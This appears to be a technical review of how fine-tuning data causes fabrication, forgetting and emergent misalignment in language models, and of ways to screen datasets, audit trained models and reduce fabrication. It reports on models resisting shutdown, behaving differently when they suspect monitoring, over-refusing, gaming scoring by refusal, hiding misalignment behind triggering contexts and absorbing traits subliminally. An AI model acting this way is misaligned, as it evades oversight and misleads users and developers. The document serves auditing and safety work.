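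Low uncertainty is also only a weak sign that a claim is true. Wu and colleagues used the same score to try to separate true from false claims in their fine-tuned models' output. Even with the best threshold for each test, the highest balanced accuracy was about 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Measuring traits with projection difference

Neither of these tests shows whether a dataset might make a model dishonest or overconfident. For this, Chen and colleagues' 2025 study of persona vectors proposed a measure called projection difference. It uses a persona vector for the trait in question. For a dataset, the measure is

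projection difference = average of v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the training answer, and y′ is the model's own answer before training. The model's activation for a prompt and answer is a(x, y), and v is the persona vector. A positive result means the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do.

Subtracting the model's own answers matters because some prompts bring out a trait by themselves. For example, customer-service conversations may score high for sycophancy, but if the model already answers such prompts in the same tone, training on them should change little. A simpler version, the vector filter, uses only v · a(x, y), which is faster because the model doesn't have to generate its own answers.

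In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested how well these scores find harmful examples. They built four datasets. Half of each was ordinary, and the other half contained offensive opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They scored every example, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained a model on the rest. Removing them made the model substantially less "evil", as rated by a language-model judge. Training only on the highest-scoring examples had the opposite effect, sometimes making the model worse than training on the full dataset did.

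Projection difference and the vector filter worked well when the training data resembled the test, as with medical advice and opinions. They did much worse on the mathematics mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. This is a serious weakness because developers most need a warning when the harm appears far from the subject of the data.

They also ranked the English part of OASST1 by how likely each example was to make Qwen2-7B more evil. Training on all of it raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same ability with an evil score of 0.8. This lower score may be partly due to training on less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

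Scores from different datasets are hard to compare. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected their 20 datasets of wrong answers onto a dishonesty vector, using Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning. Within each subject, answers that were more wrong scored higher (the median rank correlation was 0.80). Across all 20 datasets, however, the dishonesty score barely correlated (0.05) with how misaligned the model became. The four subjects had different baselines, and even very wrong answers about sports scored below zero. A developer should therefore compare a dataset's score with the score of correct answers to the same questions, rather than with a fixed threshold.

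The machiavellianism vector had a much higher correlation with misalignment, at 0.78. But a developer screening a new dataset would not know in advance which trait's vector to rely on.

### False facts that pass the screens

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also ran standard content filters on their datasets of single false facts, such as that Remain won the Brexit referendum. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the answers in any of these datasets, and a GPT-4o judge scoring harm flagged at most 1.2%. Both could detect obvious harm, flagging between 76% and 99% of the answers on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

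Llama Guard seems to have reacted partly to the topic, since it also flagged 18% of the good medical advice and 49% of the prudent financial advice. The GPT-4o judge flagged none of this advice.

The filters missed the false facts because they screen for harmful content, and a wrong referendum result is not harmful to read. A fact-checker would have caught the wrong result but would approve a true update that conflicts with the model's beliefs, such as the name of a new prime minister. A recall test should catch both, because both would contradict the model's own answers.

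Both false versions scored higher than matching true datasets on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The two scored about equally high, even though the instructed-false version misaligned models more than the immersive-false one. Of the eight traits, only sycophancy was consistently higher in the more harmful version, for all seven facts tested. The model that wrote this version had been told to assert the claim without qualification, so the higher score may simply reflect that model's compliance.

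### Data that looks ordinary

A person or a language model can also read a dataset and try to predict how training on it will change a model's behaviour. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well this works on datasets designed to make prediction difficult. Using automated search, they found 6,575 datasets of about 150 prompts and answers each that look like normal training data but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The datasets cover eight behaviours, including threatening the user and resisting shutdown. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

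Twenty-one machine-learning researchers tried to predict which of the eight behaviours a dataset would cause. In 63% of trials, they named a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Random guessing would succeed half the time, because most datasets cause several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same datasets, partly because it very often answered "resisting shutdown", which was right for two thirds of them. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, while random guessing would score 12.5%.

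A strong language model is therefore better than a human expert at identifying the behaviour a dataset targets, at least when it can choose from a list of behaviours. Without a list, Claude Opus 4.8 made four guesses per dataset, and all four were wrong for 19% of the datasets.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary data has hidden effects, because the researchers deliberately searched for datasets that fool such judges. Many of the effects were also small, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training. But there is at least one real case. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after deployment.

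### Subliminal learning

Reading the data is unlikely to reveal subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output containing something other than numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

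Later work extended this to ordinary text. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026) had the teacher paraphrase existing passages and strictly checked that the paraphrases were faithful. Training on paraphrases of unrelated text still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and training on paraphrases of text that contradicted the preference raised it by 18.1 points. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new kinds of task, even after rule-based filters and GPT-4.1 had removed references to the animal.

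The risk may be limited to certain kinds of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a Qwen model fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The rate was about 13% without the system prompt used in training, and the effect disappeared when the researchers used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. They also found no transfer in Llama 3.1. But Cloud and colleagues reliably produced the effect through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public.

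Because filters that read the text can't remove the trait, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests keeping track of which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. Most evidence for transfer comes from a teacher and student that are copies of the same model, so using a different model from the student to write the data may also reduce the risk, though results for transfer between different models are mixed.

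It may also be possible to predict a dataset's effect using the student model, without training it on the data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for doing this. For data carrying a preference for pandas, the method predicted a rate of 23.2% in Qwen2.5-32B, while keyword and meaning-based filters predicted zero. The actual rate after training was 63.4%, so the prediction was a useful warning but badly underestimated the effect. On a smaller model, the method took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

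### Why influence functions come later

A different approach is to ask which training examples caused a behaviour. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model would change if one example had slightly more weight in training:

influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training example and θ is the trained weights. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) describes how the loss on z changes as the weights change, and H describes how the overall training loss curves around θ. The behaviour φ must be a number, such as the log-probability of a particular harmful answer. If the influence is positive, giving z more weight in training increases φ.

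Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made influence calculations fast enough for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one case, they searched for the pre-training text that most influenced an assistant's objection to being shut down. The most influential passages for a model with 810 million parameters only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, while those for the largest model included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew why they must leave.

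Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that influence functions can't screen a dataset before fine-tuning, because there is no behaviour to trace yet. A developer could choose a behaviour in advance and do the calculation with the base model's weights, but this would cover only problems that someone had already thought of. Influence functions are also accurate only for small changes to the starting weights, and Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss larger reorganisations of a model during training.

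Kowal and colleagues show that projection difference is a simplified version of this calculation. It replaces φ with the activation along a persona vector, and it drops the curvature H and the terms that describe how training on one prompt changes the model's activations on another. Without the terms linking prompts, the measure cannot account for how training on a mathematics problem affects the model's answer to a question about revenge, which may be why it did poorly on the mathematics data.

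In return, it is much faster and needs only the base model. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference, and 1,161 with influence functions, not counting the time to prepare H. Even influence functions may miss some causes, since *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that such tracing does not reliably find the causes of subliminal traits.

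### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks and use the results to decide where to spend more.

1. **Record who or what wrote each answer.** If a model wrote it, keep the system prompt and test that model for unwanted traits. This can miss traits that nobody thinks to test for.
2. **Look for claims about the assistant's own experiences and actions.** If an answer reports that all the tests passed, make sure the example contains the log. A recall test may treat such a claim as context and let it through. This search can miss claims that are only implied.
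3. **Run a fact-checker and a harm filter.** They catch plain errors and obviously dangerous advice, but miss true claims that the model doesn't know and true updates that it disbelieves.
4. **Run the recall test on a random sample of a few hundred answers.** If many claims turn out to be unknown, test the rest of the dataset, or use token probabilities to choose which claims to test first. Keep the wrong answers and mark claims where the model gives the same one every time. Badly worded questions will cause some mistakes, and a small sample can miss a rare topic on which the model knows nothing.
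5. **Measure projection difference for several traits, including dishonesty and overconfidence.** Compare the result with a dataset of correct answers to the same questions, and ask a strong language model to predict side effects from a list. Both can miss traits that aren't on the list and effects that appear far from the subject of the data.
6. **Fine-tune a trial copy and test it.** Use the same training method as planned for the final model, because subliminal learning can depend on it. If something goes wrong, influence functions can help find the examples responsible. A small trial model is cheaper and often informative: 82% of Ye and colleagues' datasets, which they had found using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, also affected one with 14 billion. But a trial can miss effects that appear only in larger models, late in training or in situations the tests don't cover.

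## How can a trained model be checked for acquired habits?

Checks on a dataset can only predict what a model will learn from it, so a developer has to test the model after training to find out what it did learn. A single score is hard to interpret, because a fine-tuned model that makes up answers to 80% of the questions it can't answer may have made up nearly as many before fine-tuning.

### The models to compare

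The most informative audit compares how three models answer the same questions: the original model, the fine-tuned model, and a control fine-tuned in the same way on matched data that stays within the model's knowledge. Suppose the original model fabricates answers to 40% of the questions, the control to 55%, and the fine-tuned model to 80%. Fine-tuning in general accounts for 15 points of the increase, and the unknown content accounts for the other 25. Without the control, a developer would attribute the whole 40-point increase to the unknown content.

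The control has to match the fine-tuned model in everything else, as it nearly did when Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which introduces the EMERGE benchmark, uses matched controls to study harmful data. For 12 of the 13 harmful datasets, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls barely became misaligned, so the prompts and the fine-tuning process can't explain why the other models did.

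The base model is a poor reference for judging refusals. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, found that the Llama 2 7B base model refused 7.4% of unanswerable questions and 7.1% of answerable ones, so it had almost no selective refusal for fine-tuning to damage. An audit needs to establish whether the fine-tuned model refuses less selectively than it would have after training on better data, which requires comparing it with the control.

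Saving copies of the model during training and testing each one also helps. PaLM 2-S forgot facts late in training, while the small model trained on biographies forgot them within a few hundred steps, so testing at a single point is unreliable. Later training stages can also change the result. Becker and colleagues tested public copies of OLMo 3 7B on requests for 500 biographies. The model refused nine after SFT, 200 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 229 after reinforcement learning.

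### The questions to ask

No single set of questions can detect every habit, so an audit needs several.

| Questions | What to count | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model knew before fine-tuning | Correct answers | Factual forgetting |
| Real facts it did not know | Wrong answers and abstentions, separately | Fabrication |
| Invented things and false premises, with real counterparts | Refusals of each kind | Fabrication and excessive refusal |
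| Questions far from the training subject | Each kind of misbehaviour, separately | Emergent misalignment |
| The same questions, made to resemble the training data | The same | Misalignment that depends on context |

The known facts should not appear in the training data, but some should closely resemble facts that do. Kaplan and colleagues found the most forgetting among facts similar to the new ones, so a general knowledge test could miss it.

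Finding real facts that a model does not know takes a lot of sampling. Invented subjects are cheaper, because no model can know anything about them. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, UnknownBench, on this idea. It has three parts, each with a matching set of answerable questions:

- NEC (non-existent concepts) asks about invented animals, foods, medicines, countries and so on. The researchers took the invented words from an online name generator and put them into 10 to 15 question templates for each type of concept. There are 2,078 of these questions and 2,072 about real things.
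- FalseQA has 4,730 questions. Half of them assume a relation between real things that does not exist, and the other half use the same templates without the false assumption.
- RefuNQ starts from real questions in Natural Questions and replaces a random noun in each with an invented word from NEC.

If the words from a name generator look odd, a model could learn to refuse odd-looking words without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) made more plausible names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and two other fragments produced a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". Discarding any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents left 62,411 names. Human raters found the invented technical terms as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but they found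 the invented events and works less specific than real ones.

How often a model accepts these invented names as real depends heavily on the wording of the question. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted an invented term in 6% of cases when asked directly whether it existed, but gave a meaning for it in 42% of cases when asked what it meant. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, at its low reasoning setting, accepted the term in 4% of cases when asked whether it existed and in 73% when asked about a place, such as where it was discovered. An audit that only asks "Does X exist?" would therefore miss most of the fabrication.

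Refusal rates for invented concepts also predict refusal rates for rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the two rates had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 between invented and common concepts. This supports using invented concepts as a substitute for rare ones when comparing models. It is weaker evidence about any particular rare concept, because the correlation is between average rates.

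Jung and Gonen's results also show why an audit needs its own control. They tested specialised models and their general counterparts on invented terms from the specialist's field. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B fabricated less often than the general model (47% compared with 90%), while a legal version of Mistral 7B fabricated more often (90% compared with 64%). The developers used different data and methods, so we can't tell what caused either change.

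Models that answer from documents also need to be tested on questions the documents don't answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) uses questions that require several documents and leaves one document out.

### Refusal precision and recall

Two measures summarise how well a model chooses what to refuse:

precision = (unanswerable questions refused) / (all questions refused)

recall = (unanswerable questions refused) / (all unanswerable questions)

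F1 combines them into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Becker and colleagues measured these on UnknownBench with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The table converts their RefuNQ results for Qwen3-4B into counts for a test with 500 questions of each kind, and adds a hypothetical model that refuses every question.

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Precision | Recall | F1 |
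|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original answers | 254 | 121 | 68% | 51% | 58% |
| Trained only on known claims | 396 | 237 | 63% | 79% | 70% |
| Refuses everything | 500 | 500 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The model trained on the original answers refused 254 of the 500 unanswerable questions, so its recall is 51%. It refused 375 questions in total, so its precision, the share of its refusals that were of unanswerable questions, is 68%.

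A model that refuses everything scores higher on F1 than the model trained on the original answers. The difference between the two refusal rates is harder to inflate, because it is zero for a model that refuses everything. It is 27 percentage points for the model trained on the original answers and 32 for the one trained on known claims. Training on known claims therefore made refusals somewhat more selective, but the 12-point rise in F1 overstates the improvement.

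Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the model trained on known claims would correctly refuse about 79 of them and wrongly refuse about 427 of the other 900. Its precision would fall from 63% to 16% with no change in its behaviour. Most users seldom ask about things that don't exist, so a developer should apply the two refusal rates to a realistic mix of questions.

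The 237 refusals of answerable questions are not necessarily mistakes. The questions come from Natural Questions and count as answerable because an answer exists, but a model with 4 billion parameters doesn't know many of the answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that avoiding wrong answers and avoiding unanswerable questions are separate abilities that depend on different signals in the model. It divides questions into three groups: answerable ones the model gets right, answerable ones it gets wrong, and unanswerable ones.

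An audit can do much the same by checking how the original model answered each question that the fine-tuned model refused. If the original model was right, the refusal is excessive. If it was usually wrong, the refusal is probably justified, even though a test with only two classes would count it as an error. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench, a larger collection covering six reasons why a question may have no answer, has only these two classes.

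### When refusing raises the score

Some accuracy measures reward refusals directly. For FActScore, a common measure for long answers, a fact-checker splits each answer into claims and calculates the share that the evidence supports. The overall score is the average of these shares. In the version Becker and colleagues used, a refusal counts as 100%, so a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score.

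Refusals raised the score in Becker and colleagues' own results. The model trained on known claims scored 76.4% on biographies, compared with 34.1% for the model trained on the original answers. It refused 252 of 500 requests, and those refusals contributed 50.4 of its points, so the 248 biographies it did write must have averaged about 52%. The total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues warn against reading the higher score as better writing about the same people. They report it alongside the number of refusals, the number of supported claims and the share of claims in the answers that were supported, which together show the trade-off.

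Refusals can also look like a loss of ability. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model trained on known claims scored about three points lower than the one trained on the original answers. The lower-scoring model had refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly creative-writing tasks, and the two models scored within 0.2 points of each other on the rest. A developer should check the wrong answers for refusals before concluding that training damaged a skill.

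A refusal may also contain made-up claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that their judge had classified as abstentions and found false or invented information in 11 of them. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen3-8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a plane in Atlanta. A simple search for phrases such as "I don't know" would count this reply as a success, so a sample of the refusals is worth fact-checking too.

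### Recent scores

One widely used test that treats wrong answers and abstentions differently is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. It also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

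This rate excludes correct answers, so it measures what a model does when it fails to answer correctly. At the start of November 2026, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54) and Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%). The published figures imply these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
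|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining 69% of the time, which is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so a current model can abstain on most of the questions it would get wrong. These scores describe finished models and can't show which part of training produced the habit of answering instead of abstaining.

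In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so comparing an old score with a new one would wrongly suggest that a model had got worse. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives twice as much weight to accuracy on this test as to avoiding hallucination. This still gives developers some reason to prefer a model that guesses, as Kalai and colleagues argued about benchmarks in general.

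### Comparing answers with probabilities and probes

If a fine-tuned model answers a question wrongly, its written answer doesn't show whether it has lost the fact. The probability it gives to the true answer when it is listed with false ones can help determine this, as can the reading of a truthfulness probe. The table gives the most likely explanation for some common combinations of results.

| Written answer | Probability in a list | Truthfulness probe | Likely explanation |
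|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Mostly on the true answer | Rates the true claim higher | The model learned to write a wrong answer but kept the fact |
| Wrong | Mostly on one false answer | Rates the false claim higher | A false claim has replaced the fact |
| Wrong | Spread over several answers | No clear difference | The model has no usable memory of the fact and is guessing |
| "I don't know" | Mostly on the true answer | Rates the true claim higher | The model refuses questions that it could answer |

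The developer should also take the same measurements before fine-tuning. If the probability was already spread out, the model probably never learned the fact. If it was mostly on the true answer, the model has since lost the fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the measurements disagreed after training on false answers. Such a disagreement is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the model is lying, because the list may make recall easier.

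Probes are easy to misread after fine-tuning. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. A probe could tell the two copies' activations apart almost perfectly. A probe could also separate two more copies almost perfectly after they were trained on random data unrelated to honesty, so this separation does not show that a probe detects dishonesty. LoRA training evidently changes activations in a recognisable way whatever the data contains.

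The direction that separated the honest and dishonest copies also worked badly on rephrased questions. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random dishonest example above a random honest one, fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Zolfaghari did not test whether the models still represented the correct answers, so the result isn't evidence against truthfulness probes in general.

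It does suggest that a developer should train the probe on true and false statements within one model, rather than to distinguish two models. The developer should also test the probe on paraphrases and apply it to the control. If the probe's reading changes as much in the control as in the fine-tuned model, the unknown content is not the cause.

Calibration needs a separate check. A simple method is to ask the model how confident it is in each answer, group the answers by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

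calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 right, then gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The model is 20 percentage points overconfident in the first group and well calibrated in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

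Users mostly judge a model's confidence from its tone, because few ask it for a numerical estimate. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how confident other models' answers sounded. In five of the 11 models, answers with the second-highest rating were right less often than answers rated two levels lower. The numerical estimates the models gave when asked were better calibrated than their tone. A developer who checks only those estimates could miss that fine-tuning has made every answer sound certain.

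### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single misalignment rate, based on Betley and colleagues' eight questions or a similar set. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviours separately: deception, hallucination, sycophancy, discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

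Some behaviours are common even before fine-tuning, so the benchmark expresses each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If deception rises from 50% to 70%, the shift is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A negative shift means the behaviour became less common. For each dataset, the researchers exclude test items on the dataset's own subject, so a model trained on insecure code isn't counted as broadly misaligned for writing malware. They also measure coherence, refusals and general ability, and flag any model that loses more than five points of ability while becoming more misaligned.

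They fine-tuned eight open models on each of the 13 harmful datasets. The resulting 104 models ranked in roughly the same order on the usual eight questions as on average shift (a correlation of 0.84), so the questions are a reasonable measure of how much a model changed overall. But they can miss changes in particular behaviours. On average, models fine-tuned on a dataset of bad mathematics answers gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, yet deception shifted by 0.31. Among pairs of models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

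Training on a dataset of hallucinated answers, the closest of the 13 to fabrication, led to misaligned answers to the eight questions only 8% of the time, compared with 18% for a dataset of wrong financial advice. Yet the hallucination dataset's average shift was 0.31, more than twice that of the financial dataset. A developer worried about made-up content who relied on the eight questions, the usual test, would therefore rank the two datasets in the wrong order.

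The individual shifts need careful interpretation. Between 46% and 70% of the original models' responses to the deception items already counted as deceptive, so a shift of 0.31 is a rise of only about 9 to 17 percentage points. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model answers. If fine-tuning makes a model answer more questions at the same error rate, the number of fabrications grows but the hallucination rate stays the same, so it has to be read alongside the refusal rate.

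The researchers trained each model only once per dataset, so the differences between models may partly be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B showed almost no shift on any dataset (0.001 on average), but this may not mean the model is robust. LoRA left an important part of most of its layers unchanged, so the training may have had less effect.

### Prompts that resemble the training data

A model can pass all of these tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble its training. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They studied three common ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment and found that each could hide the behaviour from general tests without removing it.

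The first is to dilute bad examples with good ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's.

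The result was stronger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations. Even when trained on 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when insecure code made up 20% of the data. Wang and colleagues had found misalignment from insecure code only when it made up at least 75% of the data, but that threshold may depend as much on the test as on the data.

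The second method is to train on good examples afterwards. A GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code seemed almost fully repaired after further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations. With the Python format, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times its rate without that format. This method left much less misalignment than dilution did.

Such low rates are easy to miss. At a rate of 0.41%, an audit that collects 100 answers to each of eight questions would find about three misaligned answers. If it found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4% (3/800) at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if one question produces most of the misaligned answers.

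The third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected. One training set mixed 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. After training without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the format of the 90 answers. After training with a prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, it almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the training prompt again. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the behaviour back.

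The results also varied a lot between training runs. With a prompt that only asked the model to be funny when role-playing, some copies never gave the name Hitler and others gave it 90% of the time. A developer who tests one copy could easily get the wrong impression of the training data.

A developer can look for conditional behaviour by listing features that recur in the dataset, such as its subject, layout, system prompt and stock phrases, and adding each one to the general test questions. The list should also include instructions that contradict the training prompt. The control model should get the same altered questions, because an unusual format may affect any model. Dubiński and colleagues ran this kind of test on models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Such models had seemed safe in Betley and colleagues' original tests. With a prompt about preparing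 a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code almost never did.

These experiments measured misalignment, not fabrication, but the same precaution makes sense for both. A model that has learned to abstain on short quiz questions may still guess when the same missing fact comes up in the middle of a report.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Zolfaghari cites an experiment in which a language model changed its behaviour depending on whether it believed someone was monitoring it. Comparing a model with a control solves this problem only if both are equally likely to suspect a test. Auditors can count how often each model mentions being tested, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. They can also make the questions look less like a test by copying requests from real users and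 changing only a name or a premise.

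## Which changes to data or training reduce fabrication?

Fabrication, factual forgetting and emergent misalignment have partly different causes, so a remedy for one may do little to prevent the others. Researchers have reduced fabrication mainly by changing the training answers or, in reinforcement learning, the rewards. To reduce forgetting, they limit how much fine-tuning can change the model's weights or outputs. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering target misalignment and other changes of character. Most studies test a remedy only against the failure it targets.

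### "I don't know" as a training answer

The simplest change is to replace the training answer with "I don't know" wherever the base model doesn't know the fact. In Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment, this taught a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions, but only when the labels matched what that model didn't know. A developer who switches base models therefore has to redo the labels.

The method also suits only short answers. If a model knows three quarters of the claims in a biography, replacing the whole text discards the part it could have learned to write correctly. Leaving out only the unfamiliar claims would be better, but Kang and colleagues point out that answers like this can be expensive to collect.

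Developers can also use "I don't know" examples to repair a model after fine-tuning, with mixed results. Shi and colleagues compared this approach with their own method, which restores selected parts of the network, and with two kinds of preference training, DPO and ORPO, which teach a model from pairs of better and worse answers. They started from versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on general questions (HotpotQA) or medical exam questions (MedMCQA). The "refusal gap" below is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, averaged over five benchmarks.

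| Repair | Refusal gap, HotpotQA model | HotpotQA accuracy | Refusal gap, MedMCQA model | MedMCQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 points | 30.7% | 35 points | 10.3% |
| "I don't know" examples | 33 points | 27.1% | 24 points | 9.6% |
| DPO | 37 points | 29.0% | 30 points | 9.5% |
| ORPO | 40 points | 29.6% | 44 points | 10.1% |
| Restoring parts of the network | 43 points | 30.3% | 46 points | 10.3% |

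On the medical model, "I don't know" examples made refusals much less selective, although F1 rose on four of the five benchmarks. The examples also lowered accuracy the most on HotpotQA. The medical results deserve less weight because 10% accuracy is worse than random guessing on a four-option exam. But both halves of the table suggest that a model needs to learn which questions to refuse, and that adding refusals does not reliably teach this.

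### Rewriting answers to fit the model's knowledge

A more precise approach changes only the claims a model doesn't know. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned training and compared four versions of it on OASST1, using Qwen3-4B.

- **FLAME**, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the base model write a new answer to every prompt that asks for knowledge. The assumption is that a model's own text stays within what it knows.
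- **UNIT** keeps the original answer but deletes the claims it marks as uncertain.
- **Evidence Rewrite** starts from the base model's own text, as FLAME does, but checks each claim against Wikipedia. Another model then writes an answer from the supported claims.
- **Recall Rewrite** starts from the original answer and puts each claim through the recall test. Another model removes the unknown claims and keeps the structure and style. The answer about dark matter, for instance, would lose its 85% figure.

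Both rewriting methods can replace an answer with a refusal when too little of it is left. The table shows how the trained models performed on requests for 500 biographies. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the other figures.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
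| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

FLAME didn't reduce fabrication, probably because a base model already guesses. The base model's answers contain fabrications, and training on them may reinforce the guessing. FLAME might do better with a stronger base model, which would make fewer errors. Evidence Rewrite, which checks the claims first, removed many of the errors but also made the biographies less informative.

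Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims by more than three quarters, but it also halved the number of supported ones. UNIT removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Compared with UNIT, Recall Rewrite removed about 4,100 more unsupported claims and about 2,500 more supported ones. That is worthwhile if an unsupported claim does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a supported claim does good, which seems likely for medical advice and less likely for film trivia.

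However, UNIT does not teach the model to decline. On UnknownBench's test of invented concepts, the UNIT model refused 38% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 44% for the model trained on the original answers. Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more of the unanswerable questions, but also more of the answerable ones. A developer who mainly wants fewer errors in answers about familiar subjects could choose UNIT, but it won't stop a model from inventing facts about unfamiliar ones.

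Both methods helped less on WildHalu, where the model already knew more. The supported share was 76.6% with the original answers, 81.2% with UNIT and 84.2% with Recall Rewrite. Recall Rewrite only slightly lowered the average score on four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction-following and truthfulness, from 69.8 with the original answers to 68.9.

Training on more ordinary data did not achieve the same result. Becker and colleagues also trained the base model on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction dataset. The resulting model refused one request, and only 34.4% of its biography claims were supported.

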